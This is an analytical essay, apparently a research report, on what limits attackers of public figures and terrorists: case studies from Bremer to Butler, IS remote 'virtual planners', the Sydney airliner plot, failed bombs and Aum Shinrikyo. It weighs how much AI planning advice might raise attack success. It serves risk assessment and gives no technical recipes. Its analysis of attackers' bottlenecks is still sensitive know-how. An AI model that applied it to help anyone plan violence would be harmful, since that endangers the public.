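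Arthur Bremer, a 21-year-old from Milwaukee, first wanted to kill President Richard Nixon. According to his diary, he followed Nixon to Ottawa in April 1972 but could not get close enough. A month later he shot George Wallace, the governor of Alabama, who was running for president, at a campaign stop in Maryland. Wallace survived but never walked again. Bremer cared little about Wallace's politics, and complained in the diary that shooting him would attract less attention abroad. He had enough planning knowledge and skill to shoot a governor but not to reach a president, so he chose the easier target. Police in Michigan had questioned him two days before the shooting and let him go.

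Lynette Fromme, a follower of the murderer Charles Manson, pointed a pistol at President Gerald Ford in Sacramento on 5 September 1975, and a Secret Service agent grabbed it. The gun contained ammunition but was not ready to fire. The jury accepted the prosecution's argument that she meant to kill Ford, but Fromme later said that she had deliberately made the gun safe before she left home. Either she was telling the truth and did not intend to kill him, or she lacked the basic skill of getting a pistol ready to fire. A better choice of time or place would not have helped her kill Ford in either case, because she had already got within arm's reach of him.

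John Hinckley's attack on Ronald Reagan in March 1981 followed months of stalking. Dietz and Martell list trips to Dayton and Nashville in pursuit of President Jimmy Carter, and visits to Yale University, where Jodie Foster, the actress he was obsessed with, was a student. At Nashville airport in October 1980 the police found handguns in his luggage. Nobody connected the guns with Carter's presence in the city that day, so Hinckley paid a fine and left. In Washington he fired six shots in about two seconds. None hit Reagan directly, but one bounced off the presidential car and lodged about an inch from his heart, and surgeons saved him. Luck turned a miss into a serious wound but also kept it from being fatal. A jury found Hinckley not guilty by reason of insanity, yet his illness had not stopped him from travelling, arming himself and waiting in the right place.

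Tetsuya Yamagami, who killed the former Japanese prime minister Shinzo Abe in the city of Nara on 8 July 2022, had unusual practical skill. He had served in Japan's navy and made his own gun. He blamed the Unification Church, a religious movement to which his mother had given large sums, for ruining his family. He first wanted to attack its leader, but could not reach her, and settled on Abe, a politician he associated with the church. He had everything he needed for the attack, and nobody had detected him. By chance, a change to the campaign schedule made only the day before brought Abe to Nara, where Yamagami lived. Yamagami's first shot missed, and his second, a few seconds later, killed Abe. A review by Japan's National Police Agency blamed both the protection plan and the guards' response to the first shot.

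On 13 July 2024, Thomas Crooks fired eight shots at Donald Trump during an election rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. He killed one spectator, seriously wounded two others and injured Trump's ear before a Secret Service sniper shot Crooks dead. Trump had turned his head just before the bullet passed, and he survived by inches. Local police had noticed Crooks behaving suspiciously more than an hour earlier, but no warning reached the agents beside Trump in time. A bipartisan task force of the House of Representatives concluded that the attack was preventable. The FBI found that Crooks had looked up events held by both Trump and President Joe Biden, which fits the Secret Service's finding that attackers often consider several targets. Meloy and Amman (2024), writing soon afterwards, declined to comment on the case but repeated that attackers of public figures in the United States are generally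 not driven by ideology.

Two months later, on 15 September 2024, Ryan Routh waited with a rifle outside Trump's golf course in West Palm Beach, Florida. A Secret Service agent spotted him and opened fire, and Routh fled without shooting. A witness had noted his car, which helped police arrest him on a motorway soon afterwards. Months earlier he had left an acquaintance a box containing a letter that described a failed attempt to assassinate Trump, but the acquaintance did not open it until after the arrest. A jury convicted him in September 2025. Of the eight cases, this is the clearest example of an attack failing because the attacker was detected. It does not show whether Routh had the nerve or marksmanship to succeed, because the agent found him before he fired.

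### Coding the eight cases

In the table, "enough" means enough for the target the person finally attacked. The detection column shows whether anyone discovered the danger in time to stop the attack.

| Case | Outcome | Knowledge | Skill | Nerve | Detection | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarajevo, 1914 | Completed, target killed | Enough | Mixed | Most held back | No | Decisive, helped the attackers |
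| Elser, 1939 | Completed, target unhurt | Enough | Enough | Enough | No | Decisive, saved the target |
| Bremer, 1972 | Completed, target paralysed | Enough | Enough | Enough | Questioned and released | Minor |
| Fromme, 1975 | Failed or foiled, target unhurt | Enough | Doubtful | Disputed | At the last moment | Minor |
| Hinckley, 1981 | Completed, target wounded | Enough | Partial | Enough | Earlier arrest, plot missed | Decisive, in both directions |
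| Abe, 2022 | Completed, target killed | Enough | Enough | Enough | No | Helped the attacker |
| Butler, 2024 | Completed, target wounded | Enough | Partial | Enough | Noticed, but too late | Decisive, saved the target |
| West Palm Beach, 2024 | Foiled, target unhurt | Doubtful | Unknown | Unknown | Decisive | Minor |

Six of the eight attacks were completed, but only two killed the intended target. A lack of planning knowledge does not clearly explain why any of the other six targets survived. It might explain the survival at West Palm Beach, if a different plan would have kept Routh hidden, but the agent's alertness explains it equally well.

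Several of the entries for chance could be classified differently. Princip had stationed himself on the route that the authorities originally announced, and the driver happened to follow it, so his success was less of a coincidence than it is often said to be. Hitler's early departure was bad luck for Elser, but any plan that fixes a time in advance runs the risk that the target will change his schedule. If that risk counts as a flaw in the plan, part of Elser's failure belongs under knowledge instead of chance. Hinckley's and Crooks's near misses are also hard to classify, because a bullet can go slightly wide through poor skill or an unlucky movement by the target, and one attempt cannot show which.

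The table also has no column for protection that works without anyone detecting the attacker. The guards around Nixon kept Bremer away without knowing he existed, and Yamagami could not reach the church leader he first wanted to attack. Such protection means an attacker needs more knowledge and skill. If the table had covered Bremer's pursuit of Nixon instead of his attack on Wallace, at least one column would have changed from "enough" to "not enough", though it would have been hard to say which.

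Differences between rows may partly reflect the purposes of the sources. The official inquiries into the Butler shooting and Abe's assassination were meant to find what the protectors had done wrong, so they describe missed warnings and badly placed guards in more detail than the attackers' mistakes. The main source for Elser is his confession to the Gestapo. Bremer left a diary full of his failures, while Crooks died without explaining himself.

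The most serious limitation is that these cases were chosen for their fame. Each became famous because the attacker got close to an important person or killed one, and so had already met most of the requirements. People with hopeless plans mostly never got that far, and their failures don't lead to inquiries. Among attackers who reach the target, planning knowledge will look common and chance will look decisive, even if poor planning stopped many others earlier. Five of the eight cases are also American, and in all eight the target was a current or former national leader, a candidate for president or the heir to a throne, so they are weak evidence about attacks on local councillors or judges. Two deaths in eight attempts is close to Jones and Olken's one in five, but with cases chosen this way, the match is a coincidence.

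The Secret Service study is much better than a list of famous cases because it was meant to include everyone who met its definition, whether or not the public had heard of them. But the definition covered only people who attacked or came close, so the 83 would not include someone who wanted to kill a president but could not work out how to begin.

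## Planning knowledge: what good advice has been worth to attackers

People who could not work out how to begin an attack rarely appear in any record, so nobody can count how many of them better advice would have helped. Two episodes in which advice became much easier to get offer a less direct test. Manuals on weapons and attacks have circulated freely for decades, first in print and later online. From about 2014 to 2017, remote planners from the Islamic State (IS), the jihadist group that at its height ruled large parts of Syria and Iraq, advised would-be attackers abroad. If a lack of planning knowledge were what mainly held attackers back, the people who got this help should have carried out more attacks, or deadlier ones.

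### Decades of free manuals

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that lack of knowledge seldom holds attackers back. Anyone who wanted bomb-making instructions has been able to find them for decades, yet no surge of sophisticated attacks followed. They infer that the main obstacles were in execution, including getting materials, building something that works and using it undetected.

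Most terrorists also choose methods that need little instruction. According to CSIS, guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of attacks in the last decade. Groups usually stick to what has worked before, because trying something new could waste money, embarrass them or alert intelligence services. Attackers without a group tend to choose even simpler methods. AVERT, an Australian research network on violent extremism, counted 22 plots in Australia between 2014 and 2018, of which nine involved knives and only four involved explosives.

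But people may choose simple attacks because they don't know how to carry out complicated ones. *Exploring the Continuum of Lethality*, a study of jihadists in Europe, found that many plots aimed at mass casualties but few achieved them, and that plotters had more ambitious targets early in their planning than later on. They may have scaled back because they lacked knowledge, but they could equally have lacked materials or accomplices, or feared getting caught. The popularity of knives is therefore weak evidence that knowledge doesn't matter.

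The lack of a surge in sophisticated attacks is better evidence, though it also has gaps. While manuals were spreading, governments were also spending far more on counterterrorism, especially after 2001. If manuals made plots better and the police stopped more of them, the number of sophisticated attacks could have stayed flat even though the manuals helped. They certainly helped some people, including the brothers who bombed the Boston Marathon in 2013 using instructions from an al-Qaeda magazine. The record rules out an effect large enough to overwhelm everything else, but a small effect is still possible.

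It also covers only one kind of help, the manual, which cannot answer a question, suggest a substitute for something the reader can't get, or find out why an attempt went wrong. Kempkey and colleagues point out that a human mentor can do all of this, but that each conversation gives an informant or a surveillance team a chance to discover the plot. They argue that AI combines the flexibility of a mentor with the secrecy of working alone.

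The weak effect of manuals may be a poor guide to the effect of an adviser, because an adviser can help with whichever step goes wrong. Suppose an attack takes ten steps, and a beginner with a manual gets each one right 80% of the time. The chance of getting all ten right is about 11% (0.8¹⁰). A better manual that made one step certain would raise this to only 13%. An adviser who caught half of the beginner's mistakes at every step would raise the success rate for each step to 90%, and the chance of getting all ten right to 35%.

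The calculation depends on the adviser catching half of the mistakes. If the beginner doesn't notice most of them, and so never reports them, the adviser's advantage over the manual shrinks towards zero. The calculation also leaves out the police, who may stop the plot at any step.

Kempkey and colleagues still judge it "likely or probable" that AI planning help will increase both the number of attempts and the share that succeed, meaning a chance of 55% to 75% on the British government's scale for intelligence assessments. They consider an increase in severity only a realistic possibility, because the physical obstacles remain. These judgements are about the direction of change, and Kempkey and colleagues warn readers not to assume that the effects are large.

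### Similar attacks with very different tolls

*Overlooking the obvious*, the September 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense, makes the opposing case by comparing how many people attacks killed. It compares San Bernardino with Paris, and the Boston bombing with the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City. It attributes the difference in deaths within each pair largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, and points out that AI can help with all three. On this view, the absence of a surge is not reassuring, because making many ordinary attacks slightly more effective could cause devastating harm in total.

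The attacks in each pair also differed in other ways.

| Attack | Deaths | Attackers | Training and experience | Outside support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma City, 1995 | 168 | One bomber and his main accomplice | Both had served in the army | Little |
| Boston, 2013 | 5 | Two brothers | No military service | Instructions from a magazine |
| Paris, 2015 | 130 | Nine men, plus helpers | Several had fought in Syria | IS trained, funded and sent them |
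| San Bernardino, 2015 | 14 | A married couple | No military service | None known from any group |

The number of attackers accounts for much of the gap in deaths between Paris and San Bernardino. The Paris attackers killed about 14 people each and the San Bernardino couple seven each, so a ninefold difference in total deaths becomes a twofold difference per attacker. This adjustment is crude, since a team can do things that the same people could not do separately. The remaining difference also reflects the Paris attackers' combat experience, money and support network in more than one country. Planning knowledge may account for part of it, but two cases are too few to show how much.

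Oklahoma City and Boston make a better comparison, because two men were behind each attack and the first still killed more than thirty times as many people. Breaking Defense attributes this to superior access to information, which is hard to accept because the Boston brothers had the internet and the Oklahoma City bombers did not. According to the article, the Oklahoma City bombers learned from their military training, printed manuals and a novel. Anyone could have bought the manuals and the novel, but the military training set them apart, and it gave them practice as well as facts. The two attacks also differed in the kind of target and in how closely the authorities were watching for such plots.

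The article's choice of pairs also matters, because each compares an extremely deadly attack with a less deadly one, and anything the deadlier attackers had more of will look like the cause. Other pairs would suggest different causes. In July 2016, one man with no known terrorist training killed 86 people in Nice, more than the San Bernardino couple and the Boston brothers combined. Some carefully prepared plots by trained men have killed nobody.

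The argument is strongest for an armed group that lacks only knowledge. The article's hypothetical example is a group of militants in Africa who capture a heavy weapon that none of them can operate, and who use AI to translate the instructions. They already have the weapon, the fighters and a place to practise, and police are unlikely to arrest them in the meantime. Lack of knowledge would be what limits them, so removing it could raise the toll of every later attack. A lone plotter in a Western city has almost none of these advantages.

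There is better evidence that experience makes attackers deadlier. Kempkey and colleagues cite the political scientist Thomas Hegghammer, who found that at most one in nine Western jihadists who went to fight abroad came back to take part in a plot at home, but that plots involving these veterans were more likely to kill. Veterans bring back knowledge, skill, contacts and a tested willingness to use violence, so their record doesn't show how much advice alone helps. Measuring that would require attackers who received advice from experienced terrorists without the rest, and the Islamic State ran something close to that experiment.

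### The Islamic State's remote planners

IS turned to remote planning partly because it had become harder to send fighters home to attack the West. *"Virtual Planners" in the Arsenal of Islamic State External Operations* (Cragin and Weil, 2018) attributes this to military pressure, intelligence work, policing and tighter security on the Turkish border. The group's leaders responded by relying on a team who found recruits abroad and guided them through encrypted messages. Most of these recruits had never met the person they were plotting with, according to Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman (2017) in War on the Rocks.

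Researchers call these coaches virtual planners, virtual entrepreneurs or cybercoaches. HSToday, a homeland security news site, traces the category to "remote communication with directives", a type of plot in Hegghammer and Petter Nesser's 2015 classification of jihadist plots. It covers only plots whose attackers had no physical link to IS, such as having trained or fought with the group. Virtual planners are the closest human precedent for an AI planner because they worked largely in writing, answered questions and adapted their advice to each attacker, but could not physically help.

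Three studies show how common such plots were. *The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State's Virtual Entrepreneurs* (Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens, 2017) uses court filings and interviews to study the American cases. *Jihadi Terrorism in Europe* (Nesser, Stenersen and Oftedal, 2016) examines plots in Europe with links to IS, and *Operation Silves* (Zammit, 2020) covers Australia.

| Where and when | Plots and attacks | With remote help | Outcome of those with remote help | Victims killed |
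|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, March 2014 to March 2017 | 38 | 8 (21%) | Seven foiled, one carried out | 0 |
| Europe, 2014 to October 2016 | 38 | 19 (50%) | Three killed people | 8 |
| Australia, September 2014 to April 2020 | Up to 24 | 5 (about 21%) | All foiled | 0 |

The three rows cover different periods, and the researchers distinguished contact from planning in slightly different ways, so small differences between the rows mean little. But remote help did not lead to many deaths in any of the three places.

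### Mostly encouragement in the United States

The most active group of planners targeting Americans was about a dozen English-speaking IS members in Raqqa, the IS capital in Syria. The FBI called them "the Legion". Their best-known member was Junaid Hussain, a former hacker from Britain.

Hussain sometimes planned attacks. Munir Abdulkader, a young man in Ohio, wanted to travel to Syria, but Hussain pushed him to attack at home and laid out an overall plan. Police arrested Abdulkader before he could carry it out. More often, planners offered moral support, religious approval or an introduction to someone else. Michael Steinbach, then a senior FBI official, said they motivated people, suggested targets and then told them, "hey, you take care of it."

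Contact with a planner often didn't help the plotters, and sometimes exposed them to the authorities. Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens report that three men in New England came under surveillance partly because one of them was in touch with Hussain. In New York State, Emanuel Lutchman received regular advice from another planner, Abu Sa'ad al-Sudani, but all three of his accomplices were working for the FBI. Al-Sudani also arranged for Mohamed Jalloh, a former member of the National Guard in Virginia, to receive $700, and introduced him to a second supporter in the United States so that they could plan an attack together, but that supporter was an FBI informant.

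Only one of the eight plots ended in an attack. In May 2015 Elton Simpson and Nadir Soofi opened fire outside an exhibition of cartoons of the Prophet Muhammad in Garland, Texas. They wounded a security guard, and police shot both men dead before they could get in. The FBI's director at the time said that one of the gunmen exchanged 109 encrypted messages with a terrorist overseas that day, and that the FBI could not read them. Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens believe that Hussain encouraged Simpson but find no clear evidence that Hussain helped plan the attack. Simpson had tried to join a jihadist group in Somalia in 2009, years before he heard of Hussain.

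One of the eight cases was barely a plot. Jalil Aziz of Pennsylvania mainly helped other people get in touch with IS, although police found weapons at his home. The eight cases do not include the two deadliest attacks by IS supporters in the United States in those years, the San Bernardino shooting and the Orlando nightclub attack in which a gunman killed 49 people. Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens connect no remote planner with either attack.

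The planners may have had more influence on whether people tried at all. Abdulkader and Lutchman first wanted to go abroad, but their planners redirected them towards attacks in the United States. Abdul Raheem Ali-Skelton of Minnesota, however, refused when Hussain and a colleague asked him to carry out an attack, and later went to prison for lying about the contact.

### More plots in Europe, but few deaths from them

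Remote planners were more active in Europe. French officials suspected one of them, Rachid Kassim, of directing more than half of the 17 plots they foiled in 2016. Besides the 19 plots with online instruction, Nesser and colleagues linked another 12 to IS's section for international operations and the network of Abdelhamid Abaaoud, who led the Paris attackers. Nearly all of those 12 involved fighters returning from abroad, so the European plots can be used to compare coached attackers with trained ones.

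Three of the remotely instructed plots killed people, eight in total. In January 2015 Amedy Coulibaly murdered a policewoman near Paris and four hostages in a Jewish supermarket. In June 2016 a man killed a police officer and his partner at their home, and the next month two teenagers killed an elderly priest in Normandy. Coulibaly, who killed five of the eight, had belonged to a French jihadist network for about a decade and had little need for instruction from a stranger.

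Stenersen's *Jihadistenes program i Europa* reports that jihadists killed 273 people in Europe in 2015 and 2016, more than in all previous years together. The eight victims of remotely instructed attackers were 3% of that total. The attacks in Paris in November 2015, in Brussels in March 2016 and in Nice killed 248 of the 273. IS had trained and sent the teams that attacked Paris and Brussels, but no contact between the Nice attacker and a planner has come to light.

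These proportions depend on what counts as remote planning. In December 2016, after Nesser and colleagues had finished their count, Anis Amri drove a lorry into a Christmas market in Berlin and killed 12 people. Investigators established that he had communicated with IS members at least once through Telegram, a messaging app. Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman wrote that the case had many of the hallmarks of remote planning, but that much about it remained unknown. Adding Berlin would raise the European toll from eight to 20. But a single known contact does not show that Amri received any useful advice, and driving a lorry into a crowd requires little advice.

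Zammit reports that Cragin and Weil found remotely planned plots less likely to kill than either plots that IS ran centrally or plots that people started by themselves. The first comparison fits the contrast with Paris and Brussels, but the second is odd, because it seems to imply that plotters did better with no help at all.

Contact with a planner may have made plotters more likely to fail by attracting the police. But the plotters who got help were not a random sample. Those who looked for a planner may have been the least able to manage alone, so they could have done worse than others even if the advice helped them. Similarly, patients who see a doctor every week die sooner than people who never see one because they are sicker to begin with. Planners may also have steered recruits towards more ambitious attacks, which fail more often. Cragin and Weil's finding makes it unlikely that remote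 advice turned incompetent plotters into highly effective ones, but it does not show that the advice was worthless.

The Australian plots show the same pattern, but there are too few of them to be conclusive. Seven of the country's 24 plots killed or injured someone, but none of the five with a remote planner did. If remote planning had made no difference, this result would still occur by chance about one time in seven.

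### The Sydney airliner plot

Most remote planners gave their recruits little detailed help. A 2017 plot in Sydney is especially informative because the coaching was thorough and the trials produced a detailed record of it.

The plot began in January 2017, when Tarek Khayat, an IS member in Raqqa, contacted two of his brothers in Sydney, Khaled and Mahmoud. Khaled had fought in the Lebanese army as a young man and had since worked as a builder, butcher and handyman. Mahmoud helped him. Tarek brought in a coach with more technical knowledge, known at the trials only as "the Controller". Danish journalists later identified him as Basil Hassan, an engineering graduate from Denmark whom the United States had already listed as a planner of attacks abroad. Hassan advised Khaled for months and checked his progress, and IS posted some of the supplies from Turkey.

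On 15 July the brothers took a bomb to Sydney airport. They had hidden it in the hand luggage of another brother, Amer, who knew nothing about it and was about to fly to Abu Dhabi on a plane with 400 passengers. After a problem at check-in, Khaled feared that someone would discover the bomb, so he removed it and Amer boarded without it. Khaled then lied to Hassan that Amer had decided himself to leave the luggage behind. The judge attributed both acts to self-preservation. The Australian police believe that airport security would have found the bomb anyway.

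The brothers then returned to other weapons, which they would have had to make themselves. Khaled had already tried to make one with instructions from Hassan, but decided it was too difficult and dangerous. He was working on another when the police arrested him, and forensic tests showed that he had made it incorrectly. The brothers had come closest to success with the weapon IS sent supplies for, and did much worse with the weapons for which they had only advice.

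Nobody in Australia except those involved knew about the plot for six months. On 26 July a foreign intelligence service, Israel's by several accounts, warned the Australian authorities, and police arrested the brothers three days later. Khaled received 40 years in prison and Mahmoud 36, the longest sentences Australian courts had given for a foiled terrorist plot.

All four requirements affected the outcome. Hassan supplied much of the planning knowledge, but the brothers lacked the skill to make weapons from instructions, Khaled lost his nerve at the airport, and detection ended the plot before he could try again. Zammit still considers it the most serious jihadist plot Australia has faced. Police had stopped most other bomb plots there before the plotters finished building anything, but the Khayats took a working bomb to the airport. Close coaching and supplies got them further than most,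 though Zammit also thinks they were more competent than many Australian plotters to begin with.

The plot also shows how much one attack can change an average based on few deaths. The 32 remotely assisted plots in the three countries and regions killed eight people, or one for every four plots. If the Sydney bomb had brought down the airliner, the average would have been almost 13 deaths per plot, about 50 times higher. The low toll is therefore a poor basis for predicting the worst that a coached attacker could do.

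### From a human planner to a model

The cases involving remote planners are fairly good evidence that advice and encouragement from experienced terrorists seldom made up for what inexperienced attackers lacked. They are weaker evidence about the value of excellent planning advice, because few recruits received any. When a planner contributed only a religious blessing and a request for a video, the plot's failure is not evidence about the value of a good plan. The Khayats received far better advice, but they are one case, and they also had help with supplies that no text can replace.

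Human planners were also scarce and vulnerable. The Legion had about a dozen members, and each could coach only a few people properly. Air strikes in 2015 and 2016 killed Hussain, two other Legion members and al-Sudani, and another influential planner surrendered in Somalia. Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens count six American plots with remote contact in 2015 and only one in 2016, although they caution that more cases might emerge from the courts.

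A model can talk to any number of people at once, so it could lead to more attacks even if its advice is no better than a human planner's. Suppose coaching raises a plotter's chance of completing an attack from 5% to 7%. If human planners can coach 50 people, they add one attack on average, while the same coaching given to 1,000 people adds 20. The number of people who want to carry out an attack limits this effect, and wider access to advice does not by itself increase that number.

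The other difference is that looking for a human planner could expose a plotter. He often advertised his views online to find one, and the planner might already be under surveillance or might introduce him to an informant. If such contact ruined many of the plots, the precedent understates the value of the advice itself. A person who consults a model avoids that contact, but the company that runs the model may notice, and many plotters would have exposed themselves anyway. Police learned about Justin Sullivan of North Carolina, another of Hussain's contacts, because his father called them.

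Human planners also offered things that a model cannot. They sent money and supplies, introduced recruits to one another and spoke for an organisation whose approval the recruits wanted. Some of their influence came from representing that organisation, and Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens suspected that planners would lose credibility with Western recruits if they no longer lived in jihadist-held territory. A chatbot starts without that authority, although it may be available at any hour and more patient.

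A model that helps with planning would share one of Hassan's weaknesses, because it too depends on its user's account. Hassan knew only what Khaled told him, and after the attempt at the airport he kept advising Khaled, who had lied to him about why it failed.

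## Execution skill: why people with instructions still fail

Khaled Khayat had written instructions and months of advice from an engineer, and he still made a weapon incorrectly. In *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), an article for the US National Institute of Justice, the political scientist Michael Kenney explains such failures by arguing that terrorism is a craft, which people have to practise before they are good at it. He spent five months in Britain and Spain interviewing militants, including former Guantánamo Bay detainees, and dozens of police officers and intelligence analysts.

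### What a manual leaves out

Kenney uses the Greek words techne and métis for the two kinds of knowledge an attacker needs. Techne is abstract technical knowledge that breaks down into explicit steps, is the same everywhere, and can be learned from a manual or an instructor. Métis is practical, tacit knowledge that people build up by doing the thing themselves, and it varies from place to place. A bread recipe is techne, while knowing from the feel of the dough that it needs more water is métis. A baker who moves to a damper climate has to relearn some of that métis.

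Kenney's *Beyond the Internet* (2010) concludes that the internet lets militants share a good deal of techne, or abstract technical knowledge, but is not much use for passing on practical know-how. His *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy, Final Report* (2008) found that terrorists learned mostly through hands-on training from other terrorists. Secrecy also limited this training. Some conspiracies kept their members apart, so beginners rarely met anyone experienced. In others, the same few people did every job, and nobody had time to become good at one.

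Kenney's cases involve two kinds of practical know-how, which he doesn't always separate: skill with weapons, and the ability to live and move around in a particular country without getting into difficulty. Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, two of the 11 September 2001 hijackers, show how little the first can help with the second. Both had trained in Afghanistan and fought in Bosnia, and al-Qaeda originally planned to use them as pilots. But they struggled to rent a flat in California, let alone learn English and finish flight training. The men who replaced them as pilots had lived in Germany for years before they joined al-Qaeda.

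The bombers who attacked Madrid in 2004 and London on 7 July 2005 had this local knowledge. Most of the Madrid group had settled in Spain long before the attack and spoke fluent Spanish. Several had also dealt in drugs, which gave them criminal contacts and practice in keeping secrets. The London bombers had grown up in Britain. Two of them trained in Pakistan, but Kenney thinks that whatever they learned there merely added to what they knew from living in Britain.

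Explaining an attack's outcome by the attackers' experience can easily become circular. If the attack works, a researcher can always find some experience that helped, and if it fails, he can say the attackers lacked the right experience. To avoid this, he would have to measure practice independently of the result, for example by counting the hours each attacker had trained, which Kenney's interviews did not allow.

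Kenney also compares two groups of attackers who were less different than he suggests. To show that education doesn't make a good terrorist, he contrasts the medical doctors behind the failed car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007 with the "petty criminals" of 7 July. But only one of the two men who carried out the 2007 attacks was a doctor. The other was an engineer, and the leader of the 7 July bombers had a degree and had worked in a primary school. Still, the 2007 attackers' education didn't guarantee success.

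### Clumsy attackers who killed

Kenney chose to study successful attacks because news reports of foiled plots are full of incompetent people. In *How Terrorists Learn* (2009), an interview for the National Institute of Justice, he said he still found basic mistakes and "sheer sloppiness" throughout the planning and execution of both the Madrid and London bombings.

A Spanish traffic officer fined Jamal Ahmidan, one of the leaders of the Madrid group, while he was driving back with the explosives, and then let him go. One of the London bombers argued with a cashier on the morning of the attack. Either incident could have ended the plot involved if somebody had looked more closely, but nobody did, and the two attacks killed more than 240 people.

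A mistake in tradecraft stops an attack only if someone notices it and acts in time, so the skill an attacker needs depends on how closely the police are watching. In Madrid, the group's carelessness didn't prevent the bombing, but investigators then used the traces it had left to find the conspirators fairly quickly. That prevented further attacks and stopped the group from passing on what it had learned. Careless attackers can evidently carry out one terrible attack, but they are less likely to carry out several.

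Kenney points out in his National Institute of Justice article that militants have to practise to become competent, but practising exposes them to surveillance. If they practise less to stay hidden, they make more mistakes, which alert police can notice. He thinks this became a more serious problem for militants in Britain, Spain and the United States as police there grew more vigilant. On this account, lack of skill and fear of detection are hard to treat as separate causes of failure, because militants who fear detection practise less and so remain unskilled.

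### Three devices that failed at the target

Foiled plots provide little evidence of the attackers' skill. Three other attempts provide more, because in each the attacker reached the target undetected and tried to set off a bomb, but it did not work.

On 21 July 2005, two weeks after the 7 July bombings, four men tried to blow up three Underground trains and a bus in London. None of their bombs exploded as intended, and nobody died. At their trial in 2007 the men said the devices were a hoax, meant as a protest. The jury didn't believe them, and each received a life sentence. Their leader, Muktar Said Ibrahim, had spent about three months in Pakistan the previous winter. Prosecutors said he had gone there to fight or to train.

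On Christmas Day 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old engineering graduate from Nigeria, set off a device on an airliner approaching Detroit with nearly 290 people on board. The device failed to destroy the plane, and passengers and crew overpowered him. According to prosecutors' sentencing memorandum, he had trained with al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, where an experienced bomb-maker gave him the finished device and taught him how to use it.

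Faisal Shahzad, a Pakistani-born American with a master's degree in business, left a car bomb in Times Square, New York, on 1 May 2010, but it did not explode. Street vendors saw smoke and told the police, and Shahzad was arrested two days later on a plane about to leave for Dubai. When he pleaded guilty, he told the judge that he had spent about 40 days with the Pakistani Taliban, including about five days of explosives training.

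All of these attackers had chosen a target, kept their secret and gone through with the attempt. A better choice of target or time would not have made the bombs work. The attackers had also been taught in person, or probably had in Ibrahim's case, which is more than any manual offers. But a beginner's failure to follow instructions can't explain all three cases, because Abdulmutallab did not have to build anything and was carrying a bomb made by an expert.

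All four bombs worked in the London attack of 7 July 2005, but none did when Ibrahim's group attacked the city on 21 July. Ibrahim had been in Pakistan at about the same time as two of the 7 July bombers. He and his accomplices had lived in London for years, so they had the local knowledge that Kenney emphasises. Local knowledge may have helped both groups reach their targets, but it couldn't make a bomb work. The difference could come from the quality of the training, the care each group took or luck, and two attacks are too few to tell. The official British reports on the 7 July bombings disagreed about whether the bombers had needed advice from someone with experience.

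Device failures also matter because they often lead to arrests. Schneier's *Why Some Terrorist Attacks Succeed and Others Fail* quotes a 2007 study of eight plots against aircraft and trains, done for the Homeland Security Institute, an American research body, which found that the authorities rarely catch terrorists in the act unless their equipment or weapons fail. Abdulmutallab, Shahzad and the four London men all went to prison, so none of them could learn from the failure and try again, whereas Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, had years to do so.

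### A rich group with years to practise

Aum began in the mid-1980s as a yoga school in Tokyo under Shoko Asahara, who came to believe that the cult should hasten the end of the world. In 1990 it spent millions of dollars on an election campaign and won almost no votes. It then tried repeatedly until 1995 to make weapons that could kill on a huge scale. Aum had money, educated members and persistence, but its failure to do so suggests that these could not make up for a lack of practical know-how.

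Much of what outsiders know about the cult's efforts comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), the result of a several-year project led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary. The team interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult, some of whom were on death row. A second edition (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) analyses the cult's difficulties further. Philipp Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the project, describes the cult's resources in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. By 1995 Aum had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, as well as offices in three other countries. It was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and then done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

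The biological programme still failed. Cult members tried several times to attack people with what they had made, but as far as anyone knows they harmed nobody. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), one member fell into a vat of what the cult believed was a deadly toxin and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning.

The chemical programme did much better. Aum released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 20 people by CNAS's count and making thousands ill. Danzig and colleagues think the programme was more capable than even the Tokyo attack suggested, according to a summary of findings reprinted in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011). Still, Aum had thousands of members and millions of dollars, and the two attacks killed fewer than a quarter as many people as one man did with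 a lorry in Nice.

Danzig explained the difference between the two programmes partly by the kind of knowledge each required. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," he said when the study came out. With chemical weapons, by contrast, someone with the right training can follow a recipe. The cult's lead biologist had more formal education than most terrorists, but he had worked with viruses, which had not given him that feel for bacteria.

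Training also mattered for the recipe. Danzig said only that a trained chemist's existing skill was enough to follow it, not that anyone could. Instructions most help people who already have the practical background to use them.

The study also attributes Aum's failures to the way it ran its programmes. The leaders did the most important work themselves, which kept it secret but cut them off from people with the skills they lacked. The cult's strict hierarchy let it start and fund programmes quickly, but left decisions to people who were poorly placed to judge them. CNAS adds that leaders often exaggerated their projects' progress to please Asahara.

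Fear of the police made all of this worse, though the police did very little. In the autumn of 1990 they arrested three of the cult's leaders for buying land fraudulently, without knowing that Aum was building a chemical weapons plant on it. But the cult took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming, dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, and did not revive the biological programme until 1992.

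How much AI could have helped Aum depends on whether it failed for lack of know-how or because of how it was organised. If Aum mainly lacked a feel for laboratory work, written advice would have helped it only a little. If it mainly lacked specialists because it could not trust outsiders, a model that answers questions in private might have made up for some of the missing expertise. If the problem was that subordinates told Asahara what he wanted to hear, better advice might never have reached him. One case is not enough to tell which of these mattered most. The evidence also depends on prisoners' memories of events more than a decade earlier, and Danzig and colleagues warn that it has gaps.

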